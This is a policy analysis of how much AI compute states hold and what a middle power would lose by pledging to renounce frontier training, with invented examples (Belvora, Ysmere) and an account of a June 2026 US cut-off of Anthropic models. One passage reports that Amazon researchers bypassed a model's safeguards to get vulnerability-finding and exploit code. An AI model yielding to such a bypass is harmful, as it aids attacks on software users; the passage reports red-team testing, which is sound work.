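Chinese companies also train on chips abroad, which they can rent without smuggling. *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, published by the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates that rented chips abroad made up about a fifth of China's compute in November 2026. It puts their share of the compute suited to training the most advanced models higher, at a third, or roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents, because rented chips sit in larger clusters than Chinese-made ones. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put the overall share at about 24 per cent by the end of 2026, with three-quarters of it in South-East Asia, according to iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips dos EUA* (2026).

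ChinaTalk estimated more than a third in April, then lowered its estimate to a fifth when it adopted a new model of China's compute. Such estimates are uncertain because cloud companies rarely name their customers. Malaysia doesn't require data centres to disclose who uses them. The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* reports that people in the industry think about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts serves the Chinese market. A count by location credits all 1.4 gigawatts to Malaysia, even though Malaysian developers will never train on most of those chips.

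A state's usable compute can also change without anyone moving a chip. The US rule of November 2026 requires a licence to supply chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than about 760 H100s' worth of computing. At the rate used for the earlier table, 760 H100s supply about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days, which is above MIRI's threshold and well below the EU's. If the Commerce Department enforces the rule, which ChinaTalk doubts, China could lose a large part of its frontier training capacity with no change in the counts by location and ownership.

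Outside the United States and China, foreign companies often operate the AI chips. *The Global A.I. Divide* (The New York Times, 2025) reports that University of Oxford researchers checked the websites of nine large cloud companies and found data centres offering AI chips in only 32 countries. US and Chinese companies ran more than 90 per cent of these data centres. The count covers only data centres that rent chips to the public, so it excludes national supercomputers and company clusters reserved for internal use. It also gives a small data centre the same weight as a huge one.

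*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson et al., 2025) reviewed 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and recorded each operator's nationality. It used the money invested as a stand-in for computing capacity and found that US companies operated 48 per cent of the total, measured this way. The paper describes this as an initial estimate from public data, and investment is a rough proxy because it also pays for land and buildings. Still, the estimate suggests that a state's hosted compute may be close to double what companies outside US control operate there, so the hosted figure is a poor guide to what the state's own developers could do.

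### Stargate Norway counted three ways

Stargate Norway is a planned data centre near Narvik, in northern Norway. OpenAI, the Norwegian industrial group Aker and the British cloud company Nscale announced it in July 2025 and aimed to install 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026. A joint venture owned equally by Aker and Nscale was to own the site, and OpenAI was to be the first customer.

A count by location would assign all of the finished site's chips to Norway. Air Street Press lists them among Nvidia's Grace-Blackwell systems, and at 2.3 H100s each they would total about 230,000 H100-equivalents. In 100 days they could supply about 8 × 10^26 FLOP, more than the largest published training run as of September 2025. Judged by location alone, Norway would appear able to build a frontier model.

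Counted by ownership, Norway and Britain would each have about 115,000 chips. Counted by use, the chips would be American for as long as OpenAI rented them, and Norway's usable compute would rise only by whatever share Norwegian developers could get. A change of tenant would affect only the count by use.

A narrow pledge by Norway would leave OpenAI free to train at the site, and a broad one would not.

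All of this assumes that the chips arrive. In July 2026 Air Street Press still listed all 100,000 as announced, the stage before installation, so the site did not yet add to Norway's compute whether counted by location, ownership or use.

### Planned chips counted as real ones

Including planned chips can inflate a national total. A widely copied 2025 ranking that included them gives the United Arab Emirates 23.1 million H100-equivalents, second only to the United States. That is over four times Epoch AI's estimate for Google, the world's largest owner, and more than Epoch AI's figures imply for the whole world at the end of 2025.

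The ranking's own numbers should have raised suspicion. A copy on Voronoi, a chart-sharing site, credits the Emirates with around 188,000 physical chips. For the ranking to be right, each chip would have to match more than 120 H100s, but a Blackwell chip matches two or three.

The ranking almost certainly included planned sites. Epoch AI's cluster list includes projects that companies or governments have only announced, and two in Abu Dhabi, at 20 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents, make up nearly all of the Emirates' total. Three planned sites in Saudi Arabia add up to 7.1 million, and the ranking gives the country a little over 7 million. One planned site accounts for South Korea's entire score of 5.1 million. Epoch AI marks each of these entries as planned, with completion dates between 2028 and 2031, and describes the figures as very rough estimates based on each site's expected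 power capacity. The Abu Dhabi entries have no chip counts, which explains the implausible ratio of computing power to chips.

The ranking also seems to include some planned capacity twice. The smaller Abu Dhabi project is a 1-gigawatt part of the larger 5-gigawatt campus, so adding the two is a mistake even in a forecast. One of the Saudi entries is likewise the first phase of another.

The ranking gives China only 400,000 H100-equivalents, less than half of what Epoch AI's ownership data imply, excluding smuggled chips. A negotiator who relied on the ranking would try hardest to win over the Emirates and Saudi Arabia and treat China as a minor player.

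The Air Street Press tally of July 2026 separates Grace-Blackwell chips by stage. Owners had deployed 100,128 and were installing another 308,640, while 1.66 million were only announced, so just under 5 per cent of the total was running. The tally relies on public information and leaves out much of what the largest companies have, so the true share worldwide is probably higher. Counting announced chips overstates the capacity of middle powers more than that of the United States, because a single announcement can be many times larger than everything they have. Humain, a Saudi company, accounts for up to 600,000 chips in this pipeline.

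For a pledge made today, it seems best to count only deployed chips as present capacity and to list chips under installation separately, with an expected date. Announced chips belong in the estimate of what the state would have had without the pledge, heavily discounted to allow for projects that never get built. Air Street Press says that even a finished cluster may not be available to a particular developer.

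### Regional shares to 2031

How much the present distribution changes will depend largely on those announcements. Europe 2031 forecasts that world AI compute will grow from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 in 2031. Annual growth would slow from 2.2-fold to 1.25-fold, mainly because ASML cannot build chip-making machines fast enough. In its default scenario, the United States has a little under 70 per cent of the total in 2031, China about 15 per cent, Europe slightly over 5 per cent and everyone else about 11 per cent. Europe's share rises to 8 per cent in 2028 before falling back.

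The European figure comes from a database of sites of at least 10 megawatts, which total almost 21 gigawatts by 2031. France has 37 per cent of that, and Norway and Germany have 9 per cent each. France would therefore host about 2 per cent of the world's AI compute, and Norway and Germany about half a per cent each.

The forecasters assume that most announced projects will go ahead. That may be reasonable for sites already under construction, but the Air Street Press tally gives reason to doubt it for the others. The estimate for the rest of the world looks even less secure. It is 11 per cent of 370 gigawatts, or about 40 gigawatts, but the gigawatt-scale announcements that Europe 2031 names in the Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil total only 24.

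The forecast also mixes location with ownership. It lists France, Norway and Germany as the three largest "compute owners", but the database behind those shares records where sites are, and foreign companies may own much of the capacity there. China's share, by contrast, starts from Epoch AI's ownership data. Because the forecast is in gigawatts, 15 per cent for China would mean only about 7 per cent of the computing power if Chinese chips stayed as far behind in efficiency as they are now.

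Europe 2031 sketches a second scenario, in which European governments pursue compute much more aggressively and Europe reaches 15 per cent of the world total by 2031. It assumes that the world total would stay the same, since chip factories are already close to full output and chips that Europe did not buy would go elsewhere. Most of Europe's gain, about nine percentage points, would come from the American share. Even then, the 15 per cent would be spread over many states, and US companies that had built in Europe would own some of it.

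## Estimating what a state would lose by pledging

Some of what a state would lose by pledging has a market price, such as a company's lost sales. The value of other losses, such as protection against a foreign supplier cutting off access, can only be guessed, and for most middle powers these losses matter more.

### The parts of the cost

If the state has a developer, the first loss is the profit the company would have made from its own frontier models, minus what it could still make by running or adapting other developers' models. A company that sells AI to banks, for example, might switch to another developer's model and keep most of its customers. The developer's stock market value is another possible starting point, but investors base that value on expected profits, so adding the two would count the same money twice. The state does not lose the share of profits that would have gone to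 foreign investors.

If a government has already spent $500 million on a training programme, that money is gone whether or not it pledges. By pledging, it would lose only the resulting fall in value of whatever the money bought, and chips bought for training can still run finished models. Money it has promised but not yet spent would be a saving.

Data-centre investment matters only under a broad pledge. A foreign company's $10 billion data centre is worth less than $10 billion to the host, because much of the money pays for imported chips and the profits go abroad. The host gains the tax, the wages above what the same people would earn elsewhere, and whatever the site pays for electricity beyond the cost of supplying it. A pledge would remove only the part of this income that depends on training.

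Some researchers would emigrate to carry on with frontier work. The state would lose the tax they would have paid, the students they would have taught and the companies they might have started, but not their salaries, which nobody at home would have to pay any more. Emigration may be harder than it used to be. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a University of Surrey paper on the limits of national AI programmes, cites a fall of 89 per cent since 2017 in the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States. A pledge would also make it harder to bring emigrants home, and there are many of them. Abecassis and colleagues count 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than the United States and China.

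A state with a credible developer can threaten to stop buying from abroad, which may lead a foreign supplier to offer a lower price or earlier access. The value of this bargaining power is the better terms it brings. Other sources of influence would survive a pledge. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026), by Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, recommends finding a position in the AI supply chain that the United States cannot easily replace. Forethought, a research organisation, suggests hosting data centres, using a lot of AI and buying shares in AI companies. A narrow pledge affects none of these, and a broad one weakens only data-centre hosting.

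The remaining part of the loss is the option to build a model later if foreign access fails, which a state can have even without a programme today. The option's value is the probability of a cut-off multiplied by the damage a domestic model would prevent. A model that takes two years to build does not help a state that loses access for three months, so the option is much less valuable for a state starting from scratch than for one with a working developer.

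### What frontier training would have cost

The state can weigh these losses against the money it would save. In November 2025, Abecassis and colleagues projected the price of one training run and one chip cluster at frontier scale.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One leading training run | $0.5bn | $1.1bn | $2.8bn | $6.6bn |
| One leading cluster | $3bn | $5.7bn | $10.8bn | $20.6bn |

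The training figures start from an estimate of $480 million for Grok 4 and grow 2.4-fold a year, the trend from 2016 to 2024. They include electricity and the chips' depreciation during the run, but not the cost of researchers. The cluster figures give the full purchase price of the hardware. They start from the $3 billion cluster used for an earlier model, Grok 3, and grow 1.9-fold a year. For a state that builds its own cluster, adding the two rows together would count part of the chips' price twice.

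Abecassis and colleagues warn that the figures are not annual budgets, because a leading company may do several such projects a year. They also repeat Epoch AI's caution that the method used to estimate the figures has significant limitations, and they list higher forecasts. For example, the head of the US developer Anthropic expected runs costing $5–10 billion by 2026, and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast clusters costing hundreds of billions of dollars by 2028.

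In newer figures, Woodward and Rogoyski put a 2026 training programme in the hundreds of millions of dollars and a late-2027 model at $1–3 billion, close to the projected price of a run or a little below it. But they also report that costs have grown 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and at that rate the same $480 million becomes about $20.6 billion in 2028, three times the projection. The cluster projection already looks low. They price 100,000 chips at $3–5 billion and say that Colossus 2 has about 550,000, which implies roughly $17–28 billion for a cluster that exists in 2026.

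### States that could not have kept up

Suppose a government tries to stay close to the leaders by spending a tenth of what they spend on their largest training run. Under the November 2025 projection, that would cost $280 million in 2027 and $660 million in 2028, and if the trend continues, $1.6 billion in 2029 and $3.8 billion in 2030. These figures exclude researchers' pay and the cost of experiments. At some point most finance ministries would refuse to continue. The state would then have no frontier model whether or not it had pledged, but pledging at the start would have saved it the money already spent.

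A state that is not expected to reach the frontier would still lose the chance that the forecast is wrong and frontier training becomes cheap enough for a smaller state. For most middle powers that chance seems small. Woodward and Rogoyski find no state outside the United States and China on a credible path to independent frontier capability, and Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) also concludes that no middle power can alone match either country. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Race Worth Winning* treats this as a kind of freedom, since these states need not spend money on a race they would not win.

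Anton Leicht, a Carnegie fellow, is much gloomier. In a June 2026 interview with Reed, he argued that countries without their own frontier models get the economic disruption but little of the control or benefit, and that the gap will compound. He may well be right, but most of these countries would face that loss with or without a pledge.

A pledge would also have little effect on the cheaper kinds of national AI programme. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a state can run open-weight or licensed models on its own hardware for tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, and adapt one to a national language for single-digit millions. Only a very strict limit, such as the MIRI draft's on further training of existing models, would interfere with that adaptation.

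A pledged state could still match today's frontier models later. Woodward and Rogoyski say that a determined state can always build last year's model. If the computing needed to reach a given capability falls threefold a year, a state that had renounced training runs above 10^25 FLOP could legally match today's 10^26 models in about two years, unless the regime had lowered the limit by then.

Spending announcements are therefore a poor guide to what a state would lose by pledging. In April 2026 the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, published a Sovereign AI Index that tracks national AI projects. According to Woodward and Rogoyski's account of its findings, the United Arab Emirates and Japan account for more than two-thirds of all disclosed investment, so most governments' programmes are small by comparison. About 70 per cent of the tracked projects have a foreign partner,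 and four-fifths of those partners are American. The index concludes that governments that build national data centres to escape American cloud companies mostly end up depending on another part of the American supply chain. It also finds that most states adapt open-weight models rather than train frontier ones.

That dependence lowers the value of a domestic fallback. A government that falls out with Washington can keep using the Nvidia chips it already has, but it may not be able to buy the next generation, and its developer would fall behind. A "sovereign" label offers little protection, since private technology companies now sell "sovereign" data centres, clouds and language models to governments (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, 2026).

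### The cut-off of June 2026

Until June 2026 the risk of losing access to American models was mostly hypothetical. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity. According to Winter-Levy, the company had recently announced that it was extending Mythos access to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries.

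Three days after the release, the US government sent Anthropic an export control directive. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the directive covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available. Companies using Fable 5 through the big cloud platforms lost access at the same time, some in the middle of a task.

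National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model. The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic objected that weaker models, including competitors', could do the same, and that recalling models over such narrow flaws would stop nearly all new releases. This is the company's account of its own product, though it says government testers agreed the safeguards were very strong.

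The US government lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June it let about 100 US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls altogether, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the cut-off. In a letter, the commerce secretary gave Anthropic's agreement to detect and address security risks as the reason. The company had added a filter that it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time, and it promised the government earlier access to new models for testing. As of 30 June it was still working with the government on access to Mythos 5 for partners abroad.

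Winter-Levy reports that in the same month the government also barred OpenAI from publicly releasing GPT-5.6, and later removed that restriction too.

### What a fallback is worth after June 2026

The cut-off did modest direct harm because it lasted less than three weeks and covered only the newest models. Anthropic's previous leading model, Opus 4.8, remained available throughout, so a country would have gained nothing from having its own model if that model was weaker than Opus 4.8.

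The episode mattered more for estimates of how likely a longer cut-off is. It showed that the US government could withdraw a commercial model within hours, without published criteria and without exempting allies. Woodward and Rogoyski doubt it was a one-off, since other developers have reportedly accepted government approval of customers for their most advanced systems. But American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad and would resist a long ban. One case is not enough to calculate a probability, but it seems reasonable to put the chance of a serious cut-off several times higher than before June.

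The main alternative to a domestic model as a fallback is a free open-weight model. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced one called Kimi K3, and British and US government testers compared it with the leading American models. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the American models reached step 28.5. That is a large gap for a cyber-defence agency, though Woodward and Rogoyski think the model may be a capable fallback for general work. A state could store such a model and keep running it after a pledge. The supply of future open-weight models is less certain, because China could stop its companies publishing them and the United States was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese ones. As a fallback, a domestic programme is therefore worth only its advantage over the best model the state could have stored.

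This makes guaranteed access the natural compensation for a pledge. A state that gives up the means to build a substitute will want an assurance that it won't need one. Woodward and Rogoyski say such an assurance might include published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and remedies if the supplier breaks its promise. The supplying state would also give up little by offering it, because its companies want the customers anyway.

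States might not believe a guarantee of continued access to frontier models. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this problem with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis afterwards. Europe, Russia and China responded by building their own systems, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars, although many of the European states were American allies. A guarantee would be more convincing if a copy of the model ran on the pledging state's own chips, where nobody could switch it off. But the developer would worry about theft, and the copy would soon be out of date. The treaty could also release the state from its pledge if access stopped, but this would help only if the state still had people who could build a model.

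### The sum for Belvora

Belvora, the invented middle power with one developer, can serve as an example. Every figure below is made up, covers five years and ignores interest and inflation. The pledge sets the line at 10^26 FLOP, and the developer would stay some months behind the leaders throughout.

Belvorans own the whole company. It would make $3.5 billion before training costs from its own models, or $1.5 billion from running open-weight models, so the pledge would reduce these earnings by $2 billion. The company would also avoid $4 billion in future training costs, including $1 billion that unpaid government grants would have covered. Redundancy payments and cancelled contracts would cost $0.5 billion, reducing the saving to $3.5 billion. Neither the loss nor the saving includes the $0.5 billion of grants already spent.

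Two hundred researchers emigrate, and each would have been worth $400,000 a year to the rest of the economy, for a total loss of $0.4 billion over five years. Belvorans also spend $1 billion a year on foreign AI. Without a domestic alternative, they lose a 10 per cent discount on that spending, which adds up to $0.5 billion over the same period.

There is a 20 per cent chance of a twelve-month cut-off during the five years. Each month would do $2 billion of damage if Belvora relied on stored open-weight models, and $1 billion if it had its own. The domestic fallback would therefore save $1 billion a month, so its expected value is 0.2 × 12 × $1 billion, or $2.4 billion.

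A broad pledge also affects the foreign cloud company that owns 90,000 chips in Belvora. The country gains $150 million a year from that data centre. A fifth of this, $30 million a year, depends on customers who train frontier models, so Belvora loses a total of $0.15 billion. The company also plans a second site, only for training, which would cost $4 billion. Without the pledge, the site would have a 75 per cent chance of going ahead, and Belvora would receive 15 per cent of its cost in tax and extra wages. The expected loss is therefore $0.45 billion, about a ninth of the $4 billion that newspapers would report.

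| Item, $ billion over five years | Narrow pledge | Broad pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's lost profit | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Researchers who emigrate | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Bargaining power | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Domestic fallback | −2.4 | −2.4 |
| Existing foreign data centre | 0 | −0.15 |
| Planned foreign data centre | 0 | −0.45 |
| Training costs saved | +3.5 | +3.5 |
| **Net result** | **−1.8** | **−2.4** |

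The narrow pledge costs Belvora a net $1.8 billion if the chance of a cut-off is 20 per cent, but the result depends heavily on that chance. At 5 per cent, which might have seemed about right before June 2026, the fallback is worth $0.6 billion and the pledge has no net cost. A guarantee that Belvora trusted enough to bring its estimate back down to 5 per cent would therefore eliminate the net loss. This calculation leaves out whatever the army would pay for a supplier that answers to Belvoran courts, which could be a lot.

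### Four possible futures

Winter-Levy describes four scenarios that differ in the speed of frontier progress and the "frontier premium", the gap between the best models and open-source or other cheap ones. Chokepoint World combines fast progress with a large gap. Judging by the names of the other three, Tiered Access probably combines slow progress with a large gap, Transform or Die fast progress with a small gap, and Adopt for Advantage slow progress with a small gap.

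In Chokepoint World, a few companies pull ahead, others cannot copy their models, and the US government has both the means and the motive to restrict access. This makes a cut-off more likely and more damaging. A cut-off matters much less when free models are nearly as good as the leading ones. Fast progress makes it harder for a developer with a fixed budget to keep up.

The table applies this to Belvora under a narrow pledge. It assumes that if progress is fast, the developer keeps up for only two years, and its lost profit and value as a fallback count only for those years. The other entries stay the same.

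| Future | Chance of a cut-off | Developer keeps up for | Damage avoided per month | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress, large gap | 40% | 2 years | $1bn | −$0.1bn |
| Slow progress, large gap | 20% | 5 years | $1bn | −$1.8bn |
| Fast progress, small gap | 5% | 2 years | $0.1bn | +$1.8bn |
| Slow progress, small gap | 5% | 5 years | $0.1bn | +$0.5bn |

Belvora loses most by pledging when progress is slow and the gap is large, because a domestic model is then both useful and affordable. In Chokepoint World, Belvora suffers far more from depending on foreign models, but it loses almost nothing by pledging because its developer would have dropped out of the race anyway. A state that could have kept up would lose a great deal by pledging in that world.

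Both results for fast progress assume that the government would have kept paying for training after its developer fell behind. If it would have stopped after two years, the pledge saves only $1.6 billion, and Belvora loses about $2 billion in Chokepoint World and about $0.1 billion if the gap is small. Governments do sometimes stop, but a national AI champion may be hard to close when a minister is publicly associated with it.

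Winter-Levy adds that the two variables are linked and that the world may move from one scenario to another. Belvora could sign when cheap models are nearly as good as the best, then find a few years later that they have fallen behind. It would then want to be able to renegotiate its pledge.

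## Judging whether frontier development would slow: the United States, China and everyone else

A state can estimate most of what it would lose by making a pledge from its own circumstances, but the pledge's effect on the pace of frontier development depends on developers in other countries. The United States and China are the clearest cases because nearly all frontier developers are in one or the other.

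### The American lead

The leading American developers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok. The largest US technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, or about 2 per cent of US GDP, according to *The Compute Coalition*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). Epoch AI finds that the size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. After a pledge, these companies would have no revenue from new models to help pay for their chips.

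China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, according to Epoch AI, so China would lose much less revenue than the United States by renouncing frontier development. But it would also give up the only frontier programme that doesn't depend on American companies, which probably matters more to Beijing than the revenue.

The gap between the two countries' models is hard to express as a single number. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was well behind the American models in the simulated network attack of July 2026, but that test did not measure how many months behind it was. In November 2025 Abecassis and colleagues estimated that open-weight models were more than six months behind closed ones, though only about three months behind in some abilities. Their estimate is a rough guide to the gap between the countries, since the best-known Chinese models are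 open-weight and most leading American ones are closed. The examples below assume a six-month gap.

### China's shortage of chips

China has enough power and land to run every chip it can plausibly make, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, but it lacks chips. Huawei's Horinger data centre, which has an estimated 7 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity, has about 81,000 H100-equivalents and should reach 141,000 by early 2028, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. (The share is nearer 5 per cent if Colossus 2 has the 1.5 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI gives elsewhere.) At 40 per cent utilisation, Horinger could supply about 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. At that rate, it would need about two and a half years to complete a run of 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, the extrapolated size of the largest run of 2026.

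Huawei is unlikely to close the gap soon by making more chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. If Huawei used only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. If it also smuggled in ten times that amount of foreign memory in 2028, its output would reach about 11 per cent. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, made assumptions that favoured Huawei and still put its output at 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027.

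Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center* (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's new Ascend 950DT chips at another site in Inner Mongolia. Each chip is about half as fast as an H100, so the site would be about as powerful as Horinger is now. The order would take half of the roughly 320,000 chips of this type that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

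### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Neither the United States nor China has offered to limit its own training. In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting serious incidents. The White House called the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue and China's State Council called it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Both governments said its purpose was to exchange views on risks and benefits.

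Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He also said that they would keep competing. Sharing test methods presupposes that both countries will keep developing advanced models.

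When Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Trump rejected global AI rules at the same summit. The US restrictions on overseas data centres took effect that day, and China's commerce ministry had already threatened countermeasures, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. China's account of the meeting did not mention AI chips. The presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

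The two governments are therefore talking about accidents and misuse, and a mutual renunciation would be a very large step from there.

### A pledge by one compared with a pledge by both

Suppose the United States leads China by six months and the best developer anywhere else by two years. Suppose also a follower advances at today's pace while it can copy the leader's methods, and at its own pace once it is in front. Using made-up speeds, the table shows how far the world's best model would advance over three years, measured in months of progress at today's pace.

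| Who pledges | Who leads by the end | Progress in three years |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | United States | 36 months |
| China only | United States | 36 months |
| United States only | China, at today's pace | 30 months |
| United States only | China, at half today's pace | 15 months |
| Both | Another state, at a quarter of today's pace | 3 months |

If only China pledged, the best model would improve just as fast. China would still pass the effect test, because several developers near the frontier would stop and few foreign companies would want their Huawei chips. The pledge might also slow the United States indirectly. According to The Straits Times, Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. He could hardly give that reason if China had stopped, though he might find another.

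If only the United States pledged, the delay in this example would be between 6 and 21 months. MIRI argues that a halt by the leading country alone would most likely not be enough, because the country in second place would catch up and keep going. That is probably right in the long run, but the length of the delay depends heavily on how fast China could go without an American lead to follow. Huawei's output suggests that China would be considerably slower. But an American pledge would also leave Nvidia looking for customers, and Trump has already suggested that the United States could allow sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China in two or three years. If the pledge allowed those sales, the delay would be shorter.

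A joint pledge by the United States and China would slow frontier development far more than the sum of what each country's pledge would achieve alone, because neither could then take over the other's work. While the two countries are still training models, a developer two years behind them has no effect on the best model. Once both stop, that developer becomes the only source of further progress, and a pledge by its government would stop the last three months of that progress.

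### Why other states' pledges might change nothing

The argument against seeking pledges from states other than the United States and China is that Nvidia would sell the chips these states refused to someone else, their researchers and companies would move abroad, and no project near the frontier would stop, because none of these states has one.

As long as the United States and China continue frontier development, the claim about projects seems true of any single state. None of the middle-power clusters examined earlier could complete even a tenth of the largest training run of 2026 in 100 days.

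The claim about researchers is plausible too, at least for those whom foreign developers most want to hire. MIRI points out that few people can advance frontier AI, so a handful of arrivals could help the receiving country a lot. A pledge by one state might therefore slightly speed up development elsewhere. To prevent this, MIRI's draft requires members to forbid their people and companies to fund, teach or otherwise assist banned research anywhere. A state that pledged alone would struggle to enforce such a rule against people who had already left.

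Other customers do buy refused chips, although one episode suggests that this can take time. In the quarter that ended in July 2025, Nvidia sold no H20s in China, the market it had designed them for. It sold about $650 million worth to customers elsewhere, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*, but its total H20 sales still fell by $4 billion from the previous quarter. The H20 was a deliberately weakened chip that few others wanted. A pledging state would be turning down Nvidia's best chips, which should sell much faster.

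All of this assumes that chips are scarcer than sites with the power to run them. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has said that his company's biggest problem is power, not a surplus of computing capacity, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. If that is true of the industry, a chip that one country turns away may sit unused, and a country that refuses to provide a site with power causes a real loss.

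### How much delay a host could cause

Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model of a 100-megawatt AI data centre in each of ten countries. The model covers construction, equipment, electricity, taxes, revenue and the time from project approval to the first running chips. They found that time mattered more than any other factor they considered. An American site would be worth about $10 billion over its life. A one-year delay would reduce that value by roughly $540 million, doubling the price of electricity by $441 million, and removing state tax incentives by $338 million.

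Delays cost so much because a site of this size earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. Cheap land or labour makes little difference because chips make up most of the investment and cost about the same everywhere.

The table uses the study's estimates of building time to calculate how long a host's refusal would delay a company. It assumes the company already has an approved site in the United States, where building takes 24 months, and starts work there as soon as the host refuses.

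| Host | Approval to first operation | Delay if refused at approval | Delay if refused halfway through |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 22 months | 2 months | 13 months |
| United Kingdom | 34 months | none | 7 months |
| South Korea | 40 months | none | 4 months |
| Germany | 42 months | none | 3 months |

A refusal at the start causes little or no delay. On these figures, a company that Germany turned away would open 18 months sooner in Texas. A refusal halfway through causes a longer delay, especially in a country that builds quickly. The estimates leave out the time a company with no approved site in reserve would need to find land and get permits.

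Sites in different countries have fairly similar financial value. In the model, before any allowance for the war with Iran, a site in the Emirates was worth only about 3.5 per cent more than one in the United States, which ranked second. The ranking also changes easily. An extra year of delay would drop the United States to fifth, while nine months less would put it first. India would rise from fifth to second if it built a year faster. A prolonged war, with a year's delay and higher building and insurance costs, would put the Emirates sixth, nearly 8 per cent behind the United States.

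Phillips-Robins and colleagues call their conclusions tentative, because much of the relevant information is secret and individual projects vary a lot. They note that 100 megawatts is no longer enough for frontier training, and that a gigawatt site is much harder to replace. One gigawatt is the output of a typical nuclear power station. Developers in a hurry often generate their own power from gas, but this works better for hundreds of megawatts than for gigawatts, and the turbine maker GE Vernova is sold out through 2028.

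American sites may also become harder to find. New data centres in Northern Virginia can wait up to seven years for a grid connection, and legislators in several states have proposed bills to block construction. If these obstacles slow American building, a refusal by another host country would matter more.

Even then, the company could use the site refused for training to run finished models for customers, and train at a site that had been serving customers. Final training runs seem to take less than a quarter of a leading developer's chips, so most large companies probably have room to do this. A host's pledge would cause a serious delay only if its site was large and nearly ready, and the developer had nowhere else big enough to train. Ysmere, the invented state with the half-built data centre, was in that position, but such cases are probably rare.

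### Could middle powers reach the frontier together?

The replacement argument is about each state on its own, but several middle powers might build a frontier model together. If Abecassis and colleagues are right that this is possible, a joint pledge by those states to renounce frontier AI would rule out a third contender alongside the United States and China.

According to the paper, the known clusters in the G7 countries other than the United States totaled 79,000 H100-equivalents in October 2025, compared with 231,000 in China and 1,079,000 in the United States. The list of clusters is incomplete, but it suggests that the six countries together had about as much computing power as Huawei now has at Horinger. If they had linked all these chips and excluded other users, they could have supplied about 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, just over a tenth of the extrapolated compute for the largest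 training run of 2026.

The case for pooling therefore rests on planned chips, above all those for the European Union's five AI Gigafactories, which would each have at least 100,000. Abecassis and colleagues expected the Gigafactories by 2027. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, the European Commission had received 76 expressions of interest by June 2025, but a year later it had not issued its formal call for proposals and nobody had begun construction. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, received its first Nvidia chips in June 2025 and was running about 100,000 of them by that December.

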